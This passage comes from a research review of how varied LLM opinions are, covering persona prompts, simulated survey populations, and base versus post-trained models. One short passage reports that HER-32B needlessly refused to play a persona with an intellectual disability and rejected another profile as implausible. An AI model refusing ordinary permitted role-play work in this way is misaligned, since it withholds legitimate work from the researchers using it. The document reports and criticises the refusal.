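| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.597 |
| Gemini | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Kimi | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.705 |
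| Llama | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| Grok | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.665 |
| Qwen | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.695 |

Giving the 20 personas only an occupation raised *D* by 4% to 14% in all seven models. In six of them, this raised *D* more than all the later detail combined. In Llama, the two gains were about the same size.

Adding a name, age, race, gender and place increased the spread in DeepSeek and Llama, reduced it in GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini and Kimi, and did not change it significantly in Grok and Qwen. Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a wide range of associations, while demographic facts may call up a stereotype or make the model stay more consistent. The experiment did not test this explanation. Some of the difference might also come from the wording of the prompts, because in Yao's examples the occupation prompt ends with "Respond from that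 perspective" and the longer prompts do not repeat that instruction.

Human judgments weakly support the finding that more detail doesn't help. Judges read pairs of replies to the same question, one from an occupation prompt and one from a prompt with basic demographic facts, and picked the one with the broader range of viewpoints. They chose the occupation reply in 38.1% of 84 judgments and the demographic reply in 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the occupation prompt was compared with the life stories, judges again chose the occupation reply more often (44.0% against 27.4%), although *D* favours the life stories in most models. Yao told the judges not to count biographical detail as a new viewpoint, but the distance measure doesn't exclude such detail, so anecdotes may raise its scores.

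### Fewer opinions, more kinds of opinion

Personas also made the models say less. Over 20 replies, the default assistant gave an average of 338 opinions per question, and the personas with life stories gave 204. That is about 17 opinions per reply against 10. (Llama exaggerates the drop. Its default replies yielded 422 opinions per question, but only 241 when Yao raised the temperature and changed nothing else. Without Llama the average falls by about a third.)

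At equal sample sizes, however, the personas with life stories produced 13% to 61% more categories of opinion than the default, depending on the model. The increase was significant in six of the seven models.

Comparing equal-sized samples of opinions measures variety per opinion. When all the opinions in the 20 replies are counted, the gain from occupations can disappear. DeepSeek's default replies contained about 114 categories per question in total, and its replies from 20 occupations contained about 107, which is not a significant difference. The default replies were more repetitive, but they reached a similar total because they said about twice as much. In Gemini, the occupations still produced more categories in total, 203 to 139.

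### Higher temperature and requests for diversity

Yao also tried four cheaper ways to vary the default assistant's answers, on up to six of the models. Three of them did almost nothing:

- Telling the assistant to consider diverse perspectives raised *D* by between 0.001 and 0.015.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the software pick less probable tokens more often, from 0.7 to 1.0 raised it by 0.004 at most.
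- Mentioning that respondents vary in age, race, income and so on changed it by between −0.003 and 0.011.

Adding an occupation to the prompt raised *D* by 0.028 to 0.085 in the same six models. Different wording seldom changes the opinion, and even at the higher temperature, DeepSeek's answer about assertive women began almost word for word as before.

The fourth method worked better. In each run, Yao gave the assistant one of five personalities, such as "analytical, cautious" or "warm, empathetic". On average, this produced 37% of the gain from occupations.

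The three weak methods use the same prompt in all 20 runs, while the personalities and occupations change from run to run. An assistant told to consider diverse perspectives may write 20 broad but similar replies. This instruction did increase the number of opinions in five of the six models, but *D* barely measures that kind of breadth. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction is a poor way to make replies differ from one another, not that it fails to broaden a single reply.

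### One persona and a pool of personas

The same difference in design limits what the main result shows about personas. The persona condition combines replies from 20 characters, while the default condition combines 20 replies from one, the assistant. Yao's experiment therefore shows that a pool of personas has a wider range than the assistant alone, but it doesn't show whether a single persona, such as the schoolteacher, has a wider range than the assistant.

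A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two answers could be. If 20 personas contribute equal numbers of opinions, only about one pair of opinions in 20 comes from the same persona. The pool's spread is therefore roughly

*D*(pool) ≈ 0.05 × *D*(within a persona) + 0.95 × *D*(between personas)

Suppose the default assistant has a spread of 0.60 and the pool of personas has a spread of 0.67. Each persona could have a spread of only 0.40 if opinions from different personas were 0.684 apart on average. The pool would still be wider than the assistant, as in the entropy example with two groups of writers.

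To measure the spread of opinions within a persona, a researcher would ask the schoolteacher and the assistant the same question 20 times each and compare the two sets of answers. In Yao's single-reply format, each persona answers each question only once, so this comparison isn't possible. The interviews contain three answers per persona, but these aren't independent repeats, because the earlier answers remain in the model's context and the follow-up prompts request something else. The closest evidence is the fall from 17 opinions per reply to 10, which suggests that a reply in character covers a narrower range of opinions than a reply from the assistant, though some of the lost opinions may have been near-duplicates.

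Yao advises practitioners to add more personas rather than more detail. When Yao divided the 20 personas with life stories into four groups of five, between 59% and 82% of one group's categories had no close match in another group. For two random halves of DeepSeek's default opinions, the figure was about 30%. This comparison somewhat overstates the personas' advantage, because small samples miss each other's categories more often, and DeepSeek produced only about 48 opinions for each group of five, compared with more than 160 in half of the default set.

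### What conversation does to the range

The default assistant can express more opinions than it gives in its first answer. When Yao asked it twice what else it thought, *D* rose in all six models tested, by an average of 0.053. Giving 20 personas an occupation raised *D* by 0.064 in the same models. The two neutral follow-up questions therefore had about four fifths of the effect of the occupations on average, and a larger effect in Llama and Grok. Because the assistant persona could already express these further opinions, a narrow set of first answers is poor evidence that a model has lost the others. However, a model pressed for more may also give off-topic answers, which *D* would count as spread.

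At equal sample sizes, life stories increased the number of categories by 46% in single replies and 82% in interviews, but by only 15% in group discussions. This may be partly because the discussions had five personas, while the other formats had 20. The transcripts also suggest that the participants converged. On the question about assertive women, they agreed that boys learn gender roles in childhood, that the media reinforce them, and that education and exposure are the remedy.

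Yao tried to prevent this with different instructions to the participants, using one DeepSeek model and five personas:

| Instruction for the second and third rounds | Opinions per question | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the discussion (neutral) | 72 | 0.723 |
| Seek agreement | 95 | 0.690 |
| Bring out disagreements | 120 | 0.716 |
| Add viewpoints nobody has expressed | 80 | 0.680 |

Asking for agreement reduced the spread, and asking for new viewpoints reduced it even more. Yao's explanation is that participants who must add something tend to add caveats and variations to existing points, while a rebuttal stays on the subject of the claim it attacks.

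Interviews and discussions with the same five personas also produced different opinions. On average, 79% of the categories from one format had no close match in the other, so Yao recommends running both and merging the results. But the 30% baseline for this comparison comes from the default assistant's single replies, which are repetitive. Two discussions among the same personas would probably also differ by more than 30%, so the format may account for less of the gap than it seems.

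### Unexpected combinations of views

A pool of 20 personas can cover a wide range of views even if each persona is a stereotype. A harder test is a persona whose views don't usually go together. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, as with a liberal who wants a much larger military. In the Pew survey used in the paper, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

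Liu and colleagues created personas by combining 60 stances from Pew surveys with six groups: liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, men and women. Seven models, all now several generations old, wrote 50 statements for each persona. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or its opposite, and it agreed closely with human judges. The steerability score is the share of statements that support the assigned stance.

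Scores were on average 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. The gap was widest in politics, where the average fell from 92.5% to 75.9%, compared with gaps of 7.9 points for race and 4.7 for gender. When the models failed, they sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion of the persona's group, even though the prompt stated the opposite one.

The most steerable model also produced the least varied statements within a persona. The table shows each model's steerability towards a stance with no group attached and the average distance between statements by the same persona.

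| Models | Post-training | Steerability | Distance between statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 (7B and 70B) | Supervised fine-tuning | 81.1% | 0.52–0.54 |
| Tulu 2 (7B and 70B) | The same, then DPO | 87.8% | 0.43–0.48 |
| Llama 2 Chat (7B and 70B) | RLHF | 90.3% | 0.35–0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's own | 99.3% | 0.19 |

A model could score 100% for steerability by writing the same sentence 50 times, and GPT-3.5 tended somewhat toward such repetition. The distances include only statements that support the assigned stance, so they reflect the variety of ways the model expressed or defended one view. The Tulu and Llama models also had different training data, so the table cannot show that RLHF itself caused the narrowing.

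Unlike Yao's experiment, this one measures how much statements vary within a persona. Liu and colleagues used it to compare models, and to compare expected combinations with unexpected ("incongruous") ones. Statements from incongruous personas were slightly less varied (0.416 against 0.431) and relied less on exaggerated features of the persona's group. Comparing personas with the assistant's own default opinions would still require a condition with no assigned stance.

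Liu and colleagues also gave the models the original survey questions as multiple-choice items and noted which side each model preferred. The models were more steerable towards their preferred side in only 51.5% of cases, which is close to chance. A model's survey answers therefore give little indication of how well it will argue for the other side.

But post-training improved some stances more than others. The Llama models with RLHF supported the claim that legal same-sex marriage is very good for society in 87.0% of the statements written for it, compared with 71.6% for the models with only supervised fine-tuning. For the claim that it is very bad for society, the rate was 76.8% for both groups.

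### Training a model to keep an unlikely view

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to solve the problem with training. They start from the backgrounds and answers of real people in Pew surveys and ask a model to predict how each person answered a question. Their method, QuirkyMind, leaves the main network unchanged and trains small additions to it:

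1. The person's background and the question enter the model as ordinary text. A separate encoder also compresses them into one vector, which a small network converts into extra input for the model. (These are the two streams.)
2. One phase of training pulls the model's internal state towards the vector for the person's real answer and away from the vectors for the other options.
3. A second phase trains the model to put that answer into words. The two phases alternate over several turns of a simulated conversation.
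4. A final step adapts the result to a task, such as multiple-choice questions.

If *r* is the real answer and *s* measures how similar an answer's vector is to the internal state, the second step minimises

*L* = −log [ exp(*s*(*r*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*r*′)) ]

where the sum covers all the answer options. The loss is small only when the real answer is much closer than the others, however unusual that answer may be for someone with that background.

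Chu and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on people excluded from training. The models matched the person's answer 27% to 29% of the time with only a prompt, and 38% to 41% with the full method. Llama improved most on politics, from 13.8% to 48.4%, but fell from 19.2% to 18.5% on religion. Without the second step, its politics score was 13.8%, the same as with only a prompt.

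The gains are real but are weaker evidence about incongruity than the paper claims. Chu and colleagues count an answer as incongruous if it differs from the most common one in the person's group, and about 61% of their cases qualify. In Mistral, accuracy rose by 11.4 points for these answers and by 12.1 points for typical ones, so the method seems to help with both kinds about equally. On the social questions, prompting alone was less accurate for people with typical answers than for people with atypical ones in all three models, which is the opposite of what stereotyping would produce.

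A second test used PersonaChat, a set of dialogues with short and mostly conventional character profiles. QuirkyMind's replies had more varied wording than those from three other training methods. But they were also more caricatured, scoring 0.862 for exaggerated group features, against 0.725 for ordinary fine-tuning with small adapters.

Chu and colleagues sorted about 400 errors into four types:

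- Contextual drift (36%): the persona fades as the conversation gets longer, and the model returns to generic answers.
- Representation bottleneck (27%): one vector cannot hold a complicated person. It keeps the broad political orientation and loses details such as particular money worries.
- Misalignment between meaning and wording (24%): the encoder captures the persona, but the reply ignores it.
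- Mode collapse (13%): the model drops one of two conflicting views and becomes consistent.

Chu and colleagues think the method may be partly causing the last type, which it should have prevented. Training that rewards consistency can also penalise contradictions the person really holds.

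## Simulated populations compared with real people

Yao's experiment included no human respondents, so it can't show whether 20 simulated people differ from one another as much as 20 real people do, or in the same ways. A simulated pool could be far more varied than an assistant and still leave out most of the people it is meant to represent.

Researchers have compared simulated populations with real survey respondents since 2023. That year, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short demographic backstories and reproduced the distributions of opinion in the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys of US voters, according to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026). The technique became known as silicon sampling. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They compared models with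 US respondents on 1,498 Pew survey questions and found that recent models trained with human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) summarises two later results about variation around the average. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic answers vary too little and change with the wording of the prompt and the time of the test. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models misrepresent identity groups and flatten them, so that simulated members of a group are too alike.

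### Eleven hundred personalities

*The Chameleon's Limit*, by Yunze Xiao, Vivienne Zhang and colleagues, examines whole populations instead of one group or question at a time. The researchers sampled 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, social class, politics, hobbies, medical history and personality traits. They discarded 856 profiles that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual combinations that occur in real life. Eight models, four general-purpose assistants and four with extra training for role play, then played the remaining 1,144 personas.

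Each persona judged 131 moral dilemmas, introduced itself three times in free text, and filled in the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire with 44 statements and five answer options for each. The researchers also had answers from 2,058 real people, but only for the questionnaire.

Each respondent's 44 answers are a point in a 44-dimensional space, so the personas form one cloud of points and the real people form another. Xiao and colleagues compare the two clouds in three ways.

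Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. If *hⱼ* is person *j*, *G* is the set of simulated people and *N* is the number of real people, then

coverage = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[ dist(*hⱼ*, *G*) ≤ *rⱼ* ]

where dist(*hⱼ*, *G*) is the distance from person *j* to the nearest simulated person. The limit *rⱼ* is the distance from person *j* to their *k*-th nearest fellow respondent, for a fixed small *k*, so it is wider for people with unusual answers. The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. (Coverage here refers to people. The coverage defined in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* refers to valid answers.)

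Uniformity measures how clustered the simulated people are. It is about 0.5 when they are scattered at random and approaches 1 as they form tight clusters.

Complexity estimates how many independent ways people in a population differ. If the points representing them lie along a line, doubling the radius around one point takes in about twice as many neighbours. If the points lie on a flat sheet, it takes in about four times as many, and the number grows even faster in higher dimensions. If people differed only in how agreeable they were, their points would lie close to a line, even if they differed widely.

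The table gives the personality results. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait levels in the profiles (low, neutral or high) and the questionnaire scores. The trait gap is explained below.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Fidelity | Trait gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
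| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B (role play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models have a complexity between 4.6 and 7.3, about a third to a half of the human value. A single measure would be misleading for Qwen3-4B, because 80% of the real people had one of its personas near them, but the personas' answers differed in only half as many directions as the people's. Human coverage is 1.00 by construction, since everyone has fellow respondents within their own limit, and a fresh sample of people would probably score a little lower.

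When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity rose slowly and stayed far below the human values. Using more personas, as Yao advises, therefore has limited benefit, at least within one model.

### Faithful personas and exaggerated traits

The trait gap is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average scores of personas with a high level of a trait and those with a low level, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The table averages *d* over the five traits. All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had a *d* above 6. Xiao and colleagues point out that psychologists already call a *d* of 2 "huge".

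That comparison overstates the exaggeration, because the psychologists' scale describes differences between groups such as men and women, whereas these groups represent opposite ends of the trait being measured. If real people's scores follow a bell curve, comparing the top third with the bottom third gives a *d* of about 4. Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B are close to that value, but the models with high fidelity are still far above it.

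Much of the excess arises because personas within each group score almost the same. Trait scores run from 1 to 5, so two groups can be at most 4 points apart, and a *d* of 13.7 on a trait requires a standard deviation within groups of less than 0.3 points. In Qwen3-32B, personas labelled highly extraverted were therefore all about equally extraverted, whatever their other 25 attributes, and each would pass a test that checked one persona at a time.

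MiniMax-M2-Her is the exception to nearly all of this. Its population is more complex than the human one and evenly scattered, and its trait gap is small. But its coverage is 0.06, the lowest of all, and its fidelity is only 0.41. In the self-introductions, 83% of the variation in its language arose between different samples of the same persona. Random answers would also score high on complexity, because they vary in every direction. The most likely explanation is that this model mostly ignores the profiles.

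### Different tasks, different failures

The ranking of the models changed with the task. CoSER-Llama-8B had the most tightly clustered personalities, with 83.7% of its answers at the midpoint of the scale, yet it used the widest range of answers on the moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but the narrowest range of moral answers. All its personas gave the same answer on 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

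The assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers in any model. This is the opposite of stereotyping, although *Persona Collapse*, a plain-language account of the project, still reports that variation often follows demographic stereotypes. The prompt may partly explain the weak effect of politics, since it included an instruction to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer". The dilemmas also concern personal quarrels, in which the model chooses whether the narrator or someone else is wrong. Real conservatives and liberals may not differ much on those either, but this can't be checked without human answers.

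The self-introductions left out some of the persona's traits far more often than others. Averaged over the models, 89% stated the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% stated the age and 23% the social class. These figures come from a keyword search, so they miss indirect clues such as a neighbourhood.

HER-32B refused some personas. It declined to introduce a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotypes of vulnerable groups. It rejected another profile as contradictory, partly on the grounds that a neurotic and disagreeable accountant was implausible. Both count as needless refusals, and each removes a person from the simulated population. The researchers present them as examples, not as a measure of how often the model refuses.

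### Extra training for role play

Two base models can be compared with versions fine-tuned on personas. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on literary characters to make CoSER-Llama-8B, its coverage of real personalities fell from 0.47 to 0.16. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B in a similar way to make CoSER-Qwen-32B, and coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which also starts from Qwen3-32B but adds reinforcement learning to persona fine-tuning, had still lower coverage, at 0.38, although its complexity was higher.

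Training a model to play characters therefore did not make its simulated population more like a human one, and fidelity fell slightly after fine-tuning as well. However, the paper's general claim that persona fine-tuning narrows the population holds only for personality. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of answer options (a relative of the effective number of positions, with a maximum of 5) changed the other way:

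| Starting model | Before | After persona fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.99 | 4.27 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.83 | 1.95 | 3.21 |

The moral range grew in both families. Some of that growth may be noise, as with MiniMax-M2-Her, but the same doubt applies to reading any of these figures as diversity. A model tuned on dialogue from novels may become worse at filling in a personality questionnaire and pick the middle option, which would reduce coverage without removing any of the characters it can play.

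Every model in the study was already post-trained, so the comparison measures the effect of further training and cannot show whether the assistant persona caused the collapse. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because these do not reliably follow a persona prompt. They also did not test general-purpose proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

The human reference sample came only from the United States, while the personas came from six countries or more. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because a worldwide sample would be harder to cover. But some of the missing coverage may come from accurate simulation of different people. The researchers built the profiles by combining attributes, not by copying the 2,058 respondents, so a perfectly simulated Nigerian schoolchild might not resemble any American participant.

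### Simulating the people who answered

Suchecki and Florès avoided this mismatch by building each persona from a real respondent. They took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries, and put 31 of each person's answers into the prompt: their country, nine facts about their life, and their ratings of 21 personal values. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered 15 other survey questions, on subjects such as immigration, trust and religion, and the researchers compared their answers with the real person's.

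A profile only loosely predicts a real person's opinions. From the 31 profile attributes, a statistical model could predict 19% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 70% for Gemini's answers and 73% for GPT-5-mini's. Two Polish women of the same age with similar values may disagree about immigration for reasons their profiles don't include, but simulated versions of them mostly agree.

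The models' answers also varied along fewer independent dimensions than people's. The participation ratio estimates the number of dimensions, and would be 15 if the answers to the 15 questions were unrelated and 1 if a single attitude determined them all. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. This agrees with the low complexity in *The Chameleon's Limit*, even though the models, questions and method were different and the people were now matched.

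Gemini's answers, however, varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions. On whether children should learn obedience, differences between profiles alone produced about 1.2 times as much variation in each model's answers as there was in total among people's. The models applied a weak human tendency as if it were a rule, much as Qwen3-32B did with extraversion.

Interest in politics shows the opposite problem. About 20% of the real European respondents said they were not at all interested, but only 0.1% of the simulated ones did. GPT-5-mini chose "Quite interested" for 88.6% of its personas, compared with 33.2% of real respondents.

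The profile item closest in meaning to the question often decided the model's answer. On income redistribution, a person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but 14% in people's. The best predictor of people's answers was the country they lived in, which has no such obvious link to the question's wording.

Suchecki and Florès conclude that the models give the answer typical of a profile. The simulated answers correlated with the estimated average for people with the same profile at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but with the matched individual's own answers at only 0.28 and 0.26. These low figures are partly unavoidable because the prompt left out most of what distinguishes one person from another. The best prediction their statistical method could make from the 31 attributes would correlate with individuals' answers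 at about 0.44, which is still higher than either model achieved.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't restore the missing variation. Three runs of GPT-5-mini on 1,000 personas added variation equal to only 12% of the human variation that the profiles left unexplained. Some of that human variation is measurement error, which no simulation needs to copy, but the gap in predictability between simulated and human answers persisted even when the researchers assumed that the human answers were quite unreliable. The prompt was in English for every country and asked the model to role-play "a consumer", so other wordings might give different figures.

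### Every answer plausible, but not every person

A simulated population can match the real share of people who hold each opinion, yet combine opinions in ways that real people rarely do. Suppose half of a city's residents want car-free streets, half want lower taxes, and almost nobody wants both. A simulation that assigns the two opinions independently gets both totals right, but a quarter of its residents want both.

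In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured how closely simulated people match individual respondents, using 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one and took the value that 95% of respondents fall within. They then divided it by the same distance measured among real people. A score of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the respondents as another human sample would be. A higher score means that some respondents have no good simulated counterpart.

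| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same, after correcting each question's totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also uses pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than the simulation that picks every answer independently. This comparison favours the statistical methods, which Kumagae and Kaneko fitted to the same people they were trying to reproduce. The second row is fairer to the language models because it corrects the share of each answer. After that correction, the models did slightly better than independent draws, so their personas' opinions are correlated in a way that resembles real people's. But the models still did much worse than the method that used the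 real correlations.

The models failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B's personas resembled some real people but did not represent others, while GPT-5.4-nano produced people unlike any respondent on the election survey. The main tests used small or mid-sized models with little or no reasoning, but Kumagae and Kaneko also tried GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning, and a full history of the persona's earlier answers. Some of these changes let a model match or beat independent draws, but none let a model beat the statistical model with correlations.

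### Whether longer profiles compress the differences

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) claim in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that telling the model more about each person makes the problem worse. They began with personas defined by age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style, and a background. Each persona answered questions on subjects such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the network's last-layer activations over each persona's answers to get one vector per persona, then measured the mean distance between the vectors.

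| Model | Age and gender | All five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 |
| Qwen-72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 5.90 |
| Llama-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 |
| Llama-3.2-90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 6.43 |

The distances between personas shrank in every model, and most in the post-trained ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues infer that alignment amplifies the collapse. But the personas in the post-trained models started much further apart, and with full profiles they were still about as far apart as those in the base models.

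The distance between activations is also an indirect measure of opinion. As with the Assistant Axis, averages don't show how varied the answers were, and vectors can move because of tone or vocabulary. The published figures are also inconsistent. A caption gives 9.79 for the post-trained Qwen model, but the table gives 5.90 for the same stage.

The paper does test behaviour, by checking whether pairs of demographic groups that disagree more in real life also disagree more when simulated. The correlations range from −0.37 to 0.30. However, the researchers selected only pairs with strong human disagreement, which may leave so little variation to correlate that even a good simulation could score poorly. A low correlation also shows only that the model ranked the gaps between groups differently, not that the simulated groups gave similar answers.

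In a final test, personas with only an age and gender predicted the success of marketing emails with 70% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for detailed customer profiles. The detailed profiles described a brand's ideal customers, a different and probably narrower group, so the added detail may not have caused the lower accuracy.

Other evidence suggests that more detail is harmless but adds little. Yao's life-story personas produced only a slightly different spread of opinions from occupation personas. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues (2026) in which richer data about individuals made simulated people differ from one another more realistically, but the correlation between simulated answers and each person's real answers stayed at around 0.2.

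### Examples instead of personas

Real survey data in the prompt can help more than a description of a person. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the two on models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. In persona steering, the prompt asked for an answer from a group such as Democrats. Few-shot steering added five similar questions with the group's real distribution of answers. These examples reduced the error for every model except GPT-3.5.

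The examples also reduced stereotyping. The researchers asked how likely people were to read each of 235 well-known books. Real Democrats answered "very unlikely" 33% of the time, but models given a Democrat persona did so only 13% of the time. The personas apparently exaggerated Democrats' interest in reading, and adding the examples corrected most of this.

The error also depended on how the model gave its answer. Meister and colleagues measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the estimated distribution to match the real one. When GPT-4 stated a group's opinions as percentages, the error was 0.23. When the researchers instead used the model's probabilities of choosing each option, the error was 0.55, worse than assuming that all options are equally popular (0.36). On two of the three sets of questions, human volunteers who guessed the percentages had an error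 of 0.25, against 0.20 for GPT-4, so the model estimated groups' opinions about as well as people guessing about strangers.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found the same split in three newer open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. People's answers to the World Values Survey had an average entropy of 0.77. The percentages the models stated were slightly too even (entropy of 0.83 to 0.87), while their actual answers were far too concentrated (0.17 to 0.51). On more than a third of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to give.

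Some of that concentration may come from the persona prompt, which told the model to respond as a typical member of the group. The most faithful way to do that is to give the group's most common answer every time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how varied the answers would be if each prompt described a different member.

Stated percentages can also match people's answers by coincidence. Without a persona, OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages fitted Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion on these questions is divided almost evenly, so a model that spreads its percentages evenly across the answers will fit it well.

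Fine-tuning on a group's own writing is another alternative to the persona prompt. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned this way for several groups. OpinionGPT brought average answers closer to those of real people in every group, and persona prompts did so for every group except liberals. Answers still varied too little under both methods, and persona prompts more often produced a single answer for a whole group.

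## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

Nearly all the models in those comparisons had already been post-trained as assistants. To see how post-training affects the range of answers, researchers give the same prompts to a base model and to the versions its developers saved after each stage. They sample each version many times and measure how much its answers vary. If answers vary much less after a stage than before it, that stage is the likely cause.

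### Three routes from one base model

The developers of OLMo 3 publish the model at every stage of training, which few companies do. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters: the base model and 12 models trained from it by three routes.

- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
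- The Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning data came from more sources, including several OpenAI models, and the later stages were the same.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. Reinforcement learning on the base model rewarded them for things like correct mathematics or working code.

Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing. The researchers removed the written reasoning and measured the average distance between the final answers, as Yao did with opinions. The table shows how much of the base model's spread each stage removed or restored.

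| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Spread left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Both full routes ended with about a third of the original spread, but they lost the rest at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine where the loss happens. By their account, training on answers from two similar teachers narrowed the Think models so much that DPO had little left to remove.

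The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because the Instruct models were trained from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. Further training on more varied data then restored some of the spread, so −38% is the net change over both stages. This shows that varied data can widen the spread of a model that has already narrowed, but not how much the same data would have narrowed the base model.

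The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much, but they also improved little. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

### Contested topics

One of the 15 tasks used prompts from PRISM, a dataset that includes contested topics. These are the results for the base model and the final versions:

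| Model | Distance between answers | Vendi score | Contradiction score | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.408 | 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| Think | 0.091 | 1.6 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Instruct | 0.090 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| RL-Zero (range) | 0.367–0.400 | 4.2–4.6 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.35–0.44 |

The contradiction score comes from a classifier that reads two texts and estimates whether one implies or contradicts the other:

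contradiction score = 1 − mean of [ *P*(implies) − *P*(contradicts) ] over all pairs of answers

The score is 0 if all the answers imply one another and 1 if they are logically unrelated. Above 1, contradictions outweigh agreement.

Measured by distance, the final models' answers were 78% less spread out than the base model's. But their wording became more varied, and the Think model's answers contradicted one another almost as much as the base model's did. If post-training had left only one opinion on each topic, the contradiction score should have fallen much closer to 0.

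Neither measure settles whether post-trained models express fewer viewpoints than base models. A base model's answers may drift off topic, which increases the distance between them without adding viewpoints. The classifier compares only sentences in the same position in each answer, so it can miss agreement between answers that make the same points in a different order. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether the remaining contradictions are different stances or incoherence, or which perspectives the models lost.

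### Ten answers, one group

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports a smaller comparison, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B each answered every question ten times, and a program grouped similar answers. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the post-trained one. Overall, post-training reduced the diversity of the answers by a factor of 2.6.

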